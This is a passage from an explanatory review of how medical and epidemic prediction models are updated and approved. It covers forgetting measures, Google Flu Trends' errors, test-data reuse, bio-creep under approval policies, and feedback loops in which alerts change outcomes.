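Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's average errors for people with given inputs, before and after the change. E₀ and E₁ average over the old and new populations. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 14% to 20%. If the error rate among older patients then rises to 40%, the overall rate reaches 25%. Of the 11-point increase, 6 points come from the new mix of patients and 5 from worse predictions for older patients.

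When Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. They found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently. After they corrected this, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

### Keeping old abilities

An update can improve a model on new cases while making it worse on old ones. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imaging model built at Hospital A and updated with data from Hospital B's new scanners. The updated model still has to work for Hospital A's patients.

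Burgon and colleagues measure this with retention, a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test datasets:

retention = Σᵤ wᵤ S(Mᵥ|Dᵤ), for u = 0, …, v − 1

The weight wᵤ is proportional to e^(−λ(v−1−u)), so older datasets count for less. With λ = 0.5, the value in the experiments, each dataset gets 61% of the weight of the next newer one.

Suppose version 3 scores 0.60 on dataset 0, 0.74 on dataset 1 and 0.80 on dataset 2. The weights are 0.186, 0.307 and 0.507, so retention is:

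0.186 × 0.60 + 0.307 × 0.74 + 0.507 × 0.80 = 0.74

(The paper's formula for making the weights add up to 1 leaves out dataset 0, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would give a perfect model a retention of 1.23 in this example.)

Retention is an average score, so on its own it doesn't show whether the model has forgotten anything. If version 3 scores 0.60 on dataset 0, it has lost 0.22 there if version 0 scored 0.82, but nothing if version 0 also scored 0.60. *CARL-CXR* (2026) reports the loss directly. After a chest X-ray model trained on one image collection learned from a second, its AUROC on the first had fallen by only 0.012.

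Calculating all this takes a grid of scores. DIDSR's *VIGILANT*, a tool from the FDA division where Burgon and colleagues work, requires the score of every version on every dataset. Its instructions include these made-up numbers:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Version 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Version 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, gives each version's score on its own dataset. The numbers below it are later versions' scores on earlier datasets.

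Version 2 is better than version 1, as its learning of 0.2 shows, even though both score 0.6 on their own data. Version 3 has learning of 0.7, but it has only regained an ability that version 2 lost, since version 1 also scores 0.9 on dataset 3. Learning can't distinguish a regained ability from a new one because it compares each version only with the one just before it. An agency should therefore also keep an older, well-tested version as a fixed comparison.

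### Three experiments with chest X-rays

Burgon and colleagues tested their measures on simulated population changes, using chest X-rays from two repositories. They treated each combination of repository and X-ray technology as a separate population. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to detect disease, then updated it four times as the mix of populations changed. Each step had 300 test patients, half with the disease. They repeated each experiment 25 times and averaged the AUROCs.

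When one population gradually replaced another, the score and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared, and learning followed it closely. The model adapted to the new images without losing much of its ability on the old ones.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but after the initial training they froze every layer of the network except the last. Retention again stayed fairly stable, but learning never reached potential, and the score fell gradually over the four updates. The model had kept its old abilities but could not learn enough about the new population.

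When the data changed faster, moving through three populations, the score rose unevenly. It was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, so Burgon and colleagues attribute the high score more to easier test data than to a better model. At the third update, a new, harder population appeared. The score fell slightly, but retention rose because training on the harder images also helped the model with the earlier ones.

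### The trade-off between stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and stability is its ability to retain what it has already learned. Freezing most of the X-ray network increased its stability but reduced its plasticity. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (Saqib, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that outline structures in gynaecological images. Updating a small part of the network largely preserved its earlier abilities but taught it little, while broader updating taught it more but caused much more forgetting.

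The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Saqib and colleagues substantially reduced forgetting by letting different parts of the network learn at different speeds. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays earlier examples during training and protects parameters that matter for earlier tasks. The method reduced average forgetting from 20.32% to 1.91% and improved average performance.

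Retraining more of a model doesn't always improve its performance. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a comparison using RETFound, a foundation model for eye images. (A foundation model learns from broad data so that people can reuse it for many tasks.) Retraining part of RETFound gave an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.933 for leaving it frozen and training only a simple classifier on its output. On images from another dataset, the gap was wider, at 0.595 against 0.799.

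Little evidence shows how these methods work under real clinical change. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies of adapted foundation models in medical imaging. Only 173 had confirmed tests on independent outside data, and only 10 reported calibration or uncertainty. The direct evidence on repeated updating came mostly from fixed sequences of benchmark tasks. A model that can still outline a liver after learning to outline a kidney might become badly calibrated when a hospital's patients change.

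### Where the three measures can mislead

The X-ray experiments have the same weakness, since Burgon and colleagues created the population changes themselves. They also kept the share of patients with the disease at 50% throughout so that changes in prevalence wouldn't affect the results. During an epidemic, prevalence may change the most, and learning measured by AUROC wouldn't show the effect on calibration. The formulas work with any score, so an agency can also apply them to calibration error. It should reverse the signs for measures where lower is better, such as the WIS.

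A small test set can also make the measures unreliable. Suppose the scores in the worked example are AUROCs from two separate groups of 300 patients each, half with the disease. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the potential of 0.10 is about 0.02 to 0.18. The interval for the observed change of −0.02 is about −0.09 to 0.05, so the apparent decline could easily be due to chance. The learning measure is usually more precise because both versions score the same patients, and a difficult patient tends to lower both scores.

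Retention depends on the choice of λ. In the example above, it is 0.74 with λ = 0.5, but it would be 0.71 with equal weights and 0.79 with λ = 2. Staff could not tell from any of these averages that the score on dataset 0 was 0.60, so they should look at each score separately.

The right weights depend on whether the old population still matters. If Hospital A has scrapped its old scanners, forgetting them does no harm. But old flu data can become relevant again when winter returns. With monthly updates and λ = 0.5, a December version's score on data from the previous January would get less than 1% of the weight of its score on November's data, even though January may be the better guide to the coming weeks. Burgon and colleagues allow for other weights, but someone has to decide which old data are still relevant.

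Retention is especially hard to measure for a weekly forecasting system, because the current version has already learned from last year's outcomes. A health department could keep some counties' outcomes out of all updates and use them for testing, though counties in the same wave would still have similar outcomes. Learning is easier to measure, because staff can leave the previous version running in the background and score both versions on the next outcomes.

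Anjidani and colleagues offer a quicker warning than rerunning every version on labelled cases. Their score combines the average difference between two models' outputs with a measure of how far the inputs have shifted. In tests on synthetic data and standard image collections, it closely tracked the size of the change in performance on the original population. The score estimates only the size of the change, so a large improvement could trigger the same warning as a large decline. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and a new variant could easily change that relation.

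### Tracking risk and regret over time

The learning, potential and retention measures compare versions at each update. *Beyond P-Values* proposes also tracking the whole system between updates, using calibration error, the severity of the worst errors and the accumulated loss from poor decisions.

Calibration error at time t is the average gap between predicted and true risk:

ECE(t) = E[|p̂ₜ(X) − pₜ(X)|]

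Here p̂ₜ(X) is the predicted risk for people with inputs X, and pₜ(X) is their true risk at that time. Nobody can observe true risk directly, so staff must estimate it from the outcomes of many similar patients.

The paper measures the worst errors using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At the 95% level, CVaR is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 for every patient, while another has a loss of 1 for 95 patients and 20 for the other five. The second model has a slightly lower average loss, 1.95, but its CVaR is 20, compared with 2 for the first.

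The paper illustrates both measures with a simulated model in use for 12 months. The AUROC stays around 0.83, while calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and CVaR from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety limits by month 6. The simulation explains the idea well, but it isn't evidence that the method would catch real failures in time. An agency with 20 labelled cases a month would have to estimate the worst 5% from a single case.

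Regret adds up the extra losses from decisions that turned out not to be the best ones:

R(T) = Σₜ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(aₜ*)], for t = 1, …, T

Here ℓ is the loss, aₜ is the action taken and aₜ* is the best action in hindsight. An example is the hospital that can spend $200,000 on extra nurses to avoid a $1 million loss in a surge. Hiring them when no surge comes adds $200,000 to its regret, and failing to hire them before a surge adds $800,000. Three unnecessary hirings and one missed surge would add up to $1.4 million.

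Even the right decision can produce regret, though, because regret is measured in hindsight. If the chance of a surge is 23%, hiring the nurses is the right decision, but it will prove unnecessary 77% of the time. The expected regret is therefore $154,000 even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Comparing the regret of two versions makes more sense than aiming for zero. For medical treatment, regret is harder to calculate, because a doctor who treats a patient can't observe what would have happened without the treatment.

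### What a version report should contain

A version report records what changed in an update and how the new version performed. This invented example is for a sepsis model:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Version 7, replacing version 6 |
| What changed | Model retrained on visits up to March 31; alarm threshold unchanged |
| New test data | 2,000 patients from April, 200 with sepsis |
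| AUROC on the new data (95% interval) | Version 6: 0.70 (0.66–0.74); version 7: 0.78 (0.74–0.82) |
| AUROC on version 6's test data | Version 6: 0.80; version 7: 0.79 |
| Sepsis cases, all patients | 200 predicted, 200 actual |
| Sepsis cases, under 65 | 90 predicted, 60 actual |
| Sepsis cases, 65 and over | 110 predicted, 140 actual |

Version 7 ranks current patients better than version 6 and does almost as well on the older data. It predicts exactly the right number of cases overall but too few among older patients, a problem visible only in the last two rows.

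The entry for what changed should cover the whole system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, which are models that grade other AI systems' output. It recommends recording the model version, full prompts, settings and tools, and it counts a vendor's update to the underlying model as a new version even if the product name stays the same. For a system like EpiEvolve, the record should also include a saved copy of the memory.

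Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new system with the one it would replace on sealed cases that played no part in development. The people assessing the results shouldn't know which system produced them. For continued monitoring of a judge, Abou Mrad and colleagues would combine a fixed set of cases, which can reveal changes in the judge's behaviour, with fresh cases that reflect current patients. Other predictive systems could use the same combination. The report should state in advance what results would make the agency go back to the earlier version.

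Confidence intervals usually reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of test patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) adds the uncertainty from the training data, since a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. In the paper's case study, the training data accounted for 12% of the total variance for the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and 78% for the calibration slope. Doubling the number of test patients would therefore reduce the variance by about 44% for the Brier score but only 11% for the calibration slope. This matters for a system that retrains often, because each update produces another model from another sample.

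The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist for prediction models includes results in key subgroups, with confidence intervals, and the results of any updating. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) reproduces the relevant items. Calibration within each subgroup is particularly useful. A model may have a low AUROC in a nursing home simply because the residents have similar risks and are hard to rank, even if its predictions are accurate on average. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) recommends checking calibration within subgroups for this reason, but none of the studies in that review reported it.

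A model's overall performance can improve while its predictions for a subgroup get worse. Singh and colleagues retrained a model that predicts public health insurance coverage after moving it from Nebraska to Louisiana, and its overall AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.730. In one subgroup where the update made predictions worse, the AUROC was 0.418, which is below chance. The 95% interval ran from 0.246 to 0.592, so the model may have been somewhat better than chance or much worse. A version report should give the number of patients and outcomes in each subgroup, so that staff can see where they need more data before relying on the update.

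## Overfitting through repeated updating and approval

A version report helps an agency judge one update, but a self-adaptive system may go through dozens, and the agency can end up with a bad model even if the checks look careful at every step. Developers may search through so many possible signals that some match past outbreaks by chance. They may test many versions on the same data until one scores well by luck. Or the people approving updates may accept a long series of versions, each only slightly worse than the last, a gradual decline that statisticians call bio-creep.

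### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated current flu activity from what people typed into Google, a week or two before CDC published its own figures. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe how Google built it. The developers started with 50 million of the most common US searches and checked how closely each one had tracked CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. They kept the 45 that worked best together and fitted this formula:

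logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε

I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that use one of the 45 terms, and ε is the error. The formula has only one coefficient, α, so the risk of overfitting came mainly from choosing the terms. The data covered four flu seasons, from 2003 to 2007. Suppose an unrelated search has a one-in-100,000 chance of tracking four winters closely. Among 50 million searches, about 500 would do so by chance, more than enough to fill the 45 places. Searches about high school basketball, which also peak in winter, reached the top 100.

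Google checked for overfitting by holding back the 2007–08 season, and its estimates matched that season about as well as the earlier ones. But that season was another ordinary winter, so a search term that merely rose and fell with winter could pass the test as easily as one that tracked flu. Many of the chosen terms were only loosely about flu. By volume, 48% of the searches concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and another 12% antibiotics. Terms containing the word "flu" made up only 2%.

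### The errors of 2009 and 2012–13

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus spread through the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. Over the whole spring wave, Google's model detected only about 3% of the illness above the normal level for the season. People searched less than expected for complications, and those searches made up much of the model. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may also use different words when they catch flu in warm weather.

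Google released a new version of Flu Trends in September 2009. It used about 160 search terms, and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. Searches about flu symptoms made up most of the volume for those terms. The new version did well for the rest of the pandemic at the national level and reasonably well for the next two years. But in the 2012–13 season, its estimate peaked at 10.6% of visits, while the CDC figure peaked at 6.1%. Over the season, it estimated 2.7 times as much excess illness as the CDC's data showed.

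Olson and colleagues compared each version's fit in the years whose data Google used to build it with its fit in later years. In this table, R² is the share of the weekly variation in reported illness that a straight-line relation with Google's estimates explains.

| Area | Original, building period | Original, afterwards | Updated, building period | Updated, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
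| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The fit was worse afterwards, except for the updated version in New York. Both overfitting and drift would produce this pattern.

R² can also be high when errors are very large. If every estimate were double the true figure, R² would be 1. Google's national estimates had an R² of 0.90 in 2012–13, the season of its worst overestimates. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend also checking when an epidemic starts and peaks, and how large it is.

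### The dispute over what went wrong

Google's own explanation for 2012–13, given by Copeland, Romano and colleagues in *Google Disease Trends*, was that news coverage led worried people to search for flu without having it. The software had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but its designers expected news stories to affect searches for three to seven days, and the extra searching lasted for much of the season. Google had also left the 2009 model in place because it had performed well, even though Cook and colleagues had described annual updates.

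Annual updates would have reduced the error, but not by enough. In the worst week, beginning January 13, 2013, CDC reported 4.52% and Google estimated 10.56%. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data from 2003 to 2012, its estimate fell to 8.21%, which removes about 39% of the error. A different method, which like ARGO fits a separate coefficient for each search term and penalises large coefficients, produced an estimate of 5.82%. Google tried these alternatives after it knew how the season had gone, so they may look better than they would have in real use.

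Changes to Google's search engine are another possible cause of the high estimates. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu had not become more common. News coverage that winter can't explain why the estimates had been too high in almost every week since August 2011.

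The 2009 failure looks like overfitting to ordinary winters. The 2012–13 failure looks more like a change in how people searched, since the same model had worked tolerably well for several years. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Google kept the full list of search terms secret. Google had a reason for this, since searches for one of the terms rose immediately when the *New York Times* published it in 2008.

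In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) think the system deserves a better reputation than it has. They compared Google's estimates with the CDC figures available at the time, which were incomplete. Leaving out 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first published figures, though Google's figures arrived earlier. In 2012–13 it was about 33 times as large. They then built a model that corrected each new Google estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data, which reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The searches contained useful information about flu, but the system had no routine way to correct its estimates when reported illness showed they were wrong.

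### Testing many versions on the same data

Even a model built from sensible signals can get a misleading score if its developers keep using the same test data. Suppose a test set has 100 patients and a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 80% of the time in the long run. Each score varies by chance, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87.5% on average, but that version will still be right 80% of the time on new patients. In practice, versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would average about 83.7%.

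The bias can get much worse when developers use each result to design the next version, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. Suppose the diagnoses of 100 test patients are decided by coin tosses, so no model can predict them. A developer tests 101 models that guess at random, and reverses all the answers of any model that is right less than half the time. The 101 models then vote on each patient. The combined model will be right for about 79% of these 100 patients, but for 50% of any others. With 10,000 test patients, the same method would score only about 53%.

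Nobody would do this on purpose, but a developer who keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the rest is doing something similar. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, warn that developers can build chance patterns from the test data into a model without meaning to. (Jean Feng also led the work on Bayesian recalibration described earlier.)

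The simplest remedy is to test every version on fresh data, since no earlier version could have been adjusted to fit them. A weekly forecasting system gets new outcomes every week, but a surveillance tool with five confirmed cases a week does not collect enough for frequent tests. Alternatively, the people who hold the test data can reveal less about each result by rounding the scores or adding random noise, although Feng and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind need extremely large datasets to guarantee protection.

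They therefore study the most restrictive option, in which the developer learns only whether each version passed. Even a pass or fail reveals some information, which the developer can use to choose the next version. There are two possible results after one test and four possible sequences of results after two. Over T tests, a developer could in principle propose any of 2ᵀ − 1 different versions, or 1,023 for ten tests.

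To keep the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version below 5%, the testers could divide the 5% equally among all 1,023 possibilities, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each version would then have to pass at a significance level of about 0.005%. By a standard approximation, the testers would need about 3.6 times as many test patients as for a single test at 5% to have the same chance of recognising a good update.

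Feng and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. When a version passes, its share of the 5% goes to later tests instead of being lost. Their methods also account for the fact that test results for successive, similar versions tend to be correlated. In their experiments, the methods approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the error rate. The methods assume that the test patients still represent the people on whom the model will be used, so they can't correct for an out-of-date test set.

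### How small losses add up

Bio-creep can occur even if every test uses fresh data and reaches the right conclusion. The problem is known from drug trials, where researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can decline over a series of trials.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software. They call an update acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than the margin and at least one improves. With a margin of 0.05, consider a developer whose updates each lose 0.025 on one measure and gain 0.0125 on the other, alternating between sensitivity and specificity:

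| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| After update 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| After update 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| After update 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 |
| After update 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it. After 20 updates, both measures have fallen by 0.125, and the tool misses 125 more of every 1,000 true cases. Someone who compared update 2 with the original would have rejected it because it is worse on both measures.

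A developer can produce such a series without bad intentions. A company may want a tool that is cheaper to run or needs fewer measurements, and each simplification may reduce accuracy slightly. Companies have also changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their products. Software updates are much quicker and easier to release than new drugs, so losses have more chances to accumulate.

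### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six rules that a company might follow to approve new versions automatically, for example under a change plan that a regulator had approved in advance. The two simplest rules are to approve every version and to approve none after the first. Two others test each proposed version at the 5% significance level, one against the last approved version and the other against the original.

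The remaining two policies compare a proposed version with every version approved so far. They also use an error budget, because false results add up over many tests, as they do with weekly drift checks. The first policy, BAC ("bad approval count"), limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

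In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 time points. The software could divide it evenly, using about 0.013 to test each proposed version, and each share would become available again once its test had left the window. With an endless window, no share would become available again, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

For each proposal, the software starts with the oldest approved version and works forwards, stopping at the first failed test. Because of this order, the policy doesn't have to divide its allowance among the comparisons. A bad update is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier version, so it can be approved only if it wrongly passes that test. If the allowance for the proposal is 0.013, the chance of this is at most 1.3%. Over the window, these chances add up to at most 20%.

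The other policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), is more generous to developers who make real progress, because its budget grows whenever an approved version proves better than the previous benchmark and becomes the new one. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward every approval, because a developer could then gain budget by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

### What the simulations found

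Each simulation ran 50 times and followed models with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first scenario, the proposed models got steadily worse in the alternating way described above. In the second, they improved for 15 time points and then went through periods of decline and recovery. The last two tested how much improvement is lost under good policies when updates are mostly helpful, either because the developer keeps retraining on more data or because each proposal is a large improvement.

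The first two result columns in the table show sensitivity for the last version in use. The other two show average sensitivity over the whole period, because a slow policy can catch up by the end.

| Policy | Steady decline, final | Ups and downs, final | More data, average | Large improvements, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
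| Compare with last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

The policy of comparing each update with the last version allowed bio-creep. It approved about nine of the steadily worsening updates, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Comparing with the original version largely prevented this but did badly in the second scenario, because once the model had improved from about 0.70 to 0.80, a much worse version could still beat the original and be approved. The two policies with error budgets did well in both scenarios.

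Their cost appears in the last two columns. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC approved about three updates in 20 time points, while approving everything let through 18. BAC's average sensitivity was 0.037 lower, so it would have missed 37 more of every 1,000 true cases over that period. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had a sensitivity of about 0.80. (The text of the paper reports a final gap of 4% between BABR and comparing with the last version, but its table of results shows almost none.)

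When the developer retrained on more data, BAC's average was 0.097 lower than approving everything. Most of this loss came from requiring evidence at all, since comparing each update with the last version also lowered the average by 0.082. BAC's extra protection lowered it by another 0.015. That seems reasonable where a bad update could do serious harm, though an agency that badly needs a better model might disagree.

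Never updating was best in the first scenario and worst in the other three. Locking every model would prevent bio-creep, but in these simulations it would also have given up most of the available improvement.

### When the data won't stay still

The most serious objection to these policies is that their guarantees assume stable data. BAC can tolerate some change as long as a version that is better now will still be better later. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case where the better version kept changing. BAC then approved models that looked good at the time but soon became worse than the ones they had replaced. Average sensitivity was 0.687 with BAC, compared with 0.712 for never updating. The researchers recommend checking that comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before using either policy. In an epidemic, these comparisons may be unstable, and people may not find out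 until after the update.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a system that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies at once, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives each a weight. When new outcomes arrive, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate, λ, controls how quickly the weights change.

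Suppose two strategies start with weights of 0.5 each, λ is 1.6, and their losses in the latest period are 0.1 and 0.3. Their new weights are 0.58 and 0.42. The system will come to approve updates quickly if the trusting strategy keeps doing better, and will become more cautious if updates keep going wrong.

The system can also abstain, which means declining to make a prediction and, for example, referring the patient to a doctor. Each abstention has a fixed cost, δ. One of the strategies always abstains, so its loss is always δ, however much the data change. Because the system shifts weight towards strategies with lower losses, it can't do much worse than this one for long. The standard result for this kind of weighting, with m strategies, T time points and plenty of data, is:

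average risk ≤ (λδ + ln(m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ))

Here risk means expected loss, including the cost of abstaining. With δ = 0.15, ten strategies and 50 time points, the best choice of λ is about 0.7, and the limit is 0.30, or twice the cost of always abstaining. Feng proves a tighter bound by assuming a limit on how fast the data can change. For the same guarantee of 0.30, λ could be almost three times as large, so the system could approve good updates much sooner. A developer chooses a margin, ε, and then sets the learning rate so that:

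average risk ≤ δ + ε

In the simulations, δ was equal to the original model's risk and ε was 60% of δ. If the original model's risk was 0.10, the system therefore guaranteed an average risk of no more than 0.16. That limit rules out a disastrous decline in performance but still allows a considerable one. Like the guarantee for Bayesian recalibration, it covers only the average.

#### What the guarantee assumes

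The bound requires that no candidate model's risk suddenly rises by more than a set amount above its recent average. This may be realistic for gradual changes in a hospital's patients, but a new virus could push risk past that limit in a few weeks. The bound also requires accurate labels from a representative sample of current patients, which a health department relying on incomplete hospital counts doesn't have.

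The theory assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but in an epidemic the penalty would probably vary. The system would abstain more often when conditions changed quickly, which is also when doctors would have the least time to take over. For a flu forecast, abstaining could mean using CDC's ensemble instead, so the penalty would depend on how accurate the ensemble was that month.

#### Tests on changing data

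In four simulations, with and without changing data, the 12-strategy version of the system matched or beat the best fixed strategy, and no fixed strategy did well in all four. This version abstained more when updates kept failing and less when the data were stable.

Feng also tested the learning system on the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston from 2009 to 2019. Every three months, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The original model's risk rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave the lowest average risk, 0.075, while the learning system achieved about 0.08 and gradually moved towards approving everything. Caution raised the average risk slightly here because the updates were mostly good. However, the hospital had shifted the dates of the records within each year to protect privacy, which would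 have hidden some of the drift.

Feng used Yelp reviews because they have exact dates, and had models predict each reviewer's rating from 1 to 5. The locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeatedly testing updates against a fixed standard worked best, and the learning system did almost as well. Predicting star ratings is very different from predicting sepsis, but the test did include real drift.

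### A pathology system that retrains itself

*Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically determines when to learn from new images. The system classifies images of glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filters, from patients with lupus as proliferative or not, a distinction that affects treatment. An expert labelled 9,674 images. The researchers used 85% to build the model and 13.5% to test it, and set aside the rest as "new" images.

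For each new image, the system works like this:

1. It checks that the image resembles the training images.
2. It makes 250 predictions with small random changes to the network, and continues only if they show little uncertainty.
3. It adds the image to the training data, using its own prediction as the label, and retrains.
4. It tests the new model on the same test images as before. It accepts the update if accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity have each fallen by no more than 5%, and the uncertainty threshold for choosing images has risen by no more than 5%.

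The 5% is relative to the earlier score, so a sensitivity of 80% could fall to 76%. Whether the gate prevents bio-creep depends on which earlier score it uses. The researchers give the formula (X − Y)/Y × 100 but don't define Y. They report changes "from the original results", so in the experiments Y was the original model's score. But in each experiment they added a single image to the original training data, and they never made a second update on top of the first. They don't say whether Y would change after an accepted update.

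The published percentages imply that the test set had 257 proliferative images and that the original model recognised 161 of them, or 62.6%. If the gate always compared updates with the original model, sensitivity could never fall below about 59.5%. If it compared them with the latest accepted version, the minimum would drop with each update that lost sensitivity. Twenty updates that each lost the full 5% would leave sensitivity at 62.6% × 0.95²⁰, or about 22%.

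This is a worst case, but the results are somewhat worrying. Sensitivity fell in all five experiments, by between 2.5% and 4.3%, and the retrained models recognised 154 to 157 of the proliferative images. Daouk and colleagues describe the changes as negligible. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because about 80% of the images were non-proliferative and specificity rose slightly. One extra image among more than 8,000 seems unlikely to have caused these losses. Something about the retraining itself may have made the models less likely to classify an image as proliferative. If so, the losses might not accumulate, but only a test with successive updates could show whether they do.

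The system also uses the same test images both to set the uncertainty threshold for selecting new training data and to judge whether an update passes. With repeated use, it could increasingly select updates that happen to suit those images. No expert checks the new labels, so a confident mistake would enter the training data as if it were correct. Because the system accepts only familiar images, it would learn little from a new scanner or an unusual form of the disease. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest that people could review the images it rejects.

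The gate also does not check for large falls in the uncertainty threshold. In one experiment, the threshold fell by 90%, from 0.247 to 0.024. One of the five images had an uncertainty of 0.117, so the system could learn from it under the original threshold but would have rejected it under the new one. A single accepted update might therefore stop the system from learning from many of the images it was designed to use.

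A safer gate would keep the original model as a permanent reference, compare each update with every accepted version, and set a minimum sensitivity for every update. It would also need new images with expert labels, because even a comparison with the right version can mislead if both versions have been tuned to the same 257 proliferative images.

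## When the system's advice changes the data it learns from

Most health predictions are about the future, and people act on them. A warning that leads to treatment can prevent the outcome it predicted, and the system then learns from a record in which the warning looks wrong. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes decisions that in turn change the data it later learns from. A kidney image, by contrast, stays the same whatever the software predicts, so an expert can still label it correctly afterwards.

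### How retraining can switch off a useful alert

A hospital's model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, meaning that 400 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The software alerts staff whenever the risk is at least 30%. Staff treat all 1,000 patients, the treatment halves their risk, and 200 deteriorate.

The records now show a predicted risk of 40% and an outcome rate of 20%. The model appears to greatly overestimate risk, although it correctly predicted what would have happened without treatment. When it retrains on these records, it learns to predict a 20% risk for similar patients. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, and 400 of the next 1,000 such patients deteriorate.

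If the model then retrains on only these latest patients, its prediction returns to 40% and the alerts resume. This cycle could repeat indefinitely. The problem would be harder to notice in a model that made a tiny correction after every patient. Its prediction would drift down with good outcomes while the alerts were on and back up with bad outcomes while they were off. It would stay around 30%, with alerts on about half the time. About 300 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. The guarantee for Bayesian recalibration wouldn't prevent this, because it is defined by loss on the recorded outcomes.

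### Surge forecasts and testing hotspots

The same thing can happen to an outbreak forecast. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 admissions, officials respond with vaccination and masks in care homes, and only 600 people are admitted. The forecast is off by 400, even if it was exactly right about what would have happened without the measures. Another model that predicted 600 because it failed to detect the coming wave would be scored as more accurate.

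People also change their behaviour without any official order. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a loop in which rising cases make people more cautious, which reduces later cases. When a government announces new restrictions, the patterns in earlier data stop holding, just when accurate forecasts matter most. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites an analysis of the COVID-19 death projections that CDC collected. In that analysis, models that represented both transmission and people's changing behaviour tended to be more accurate over long periods.

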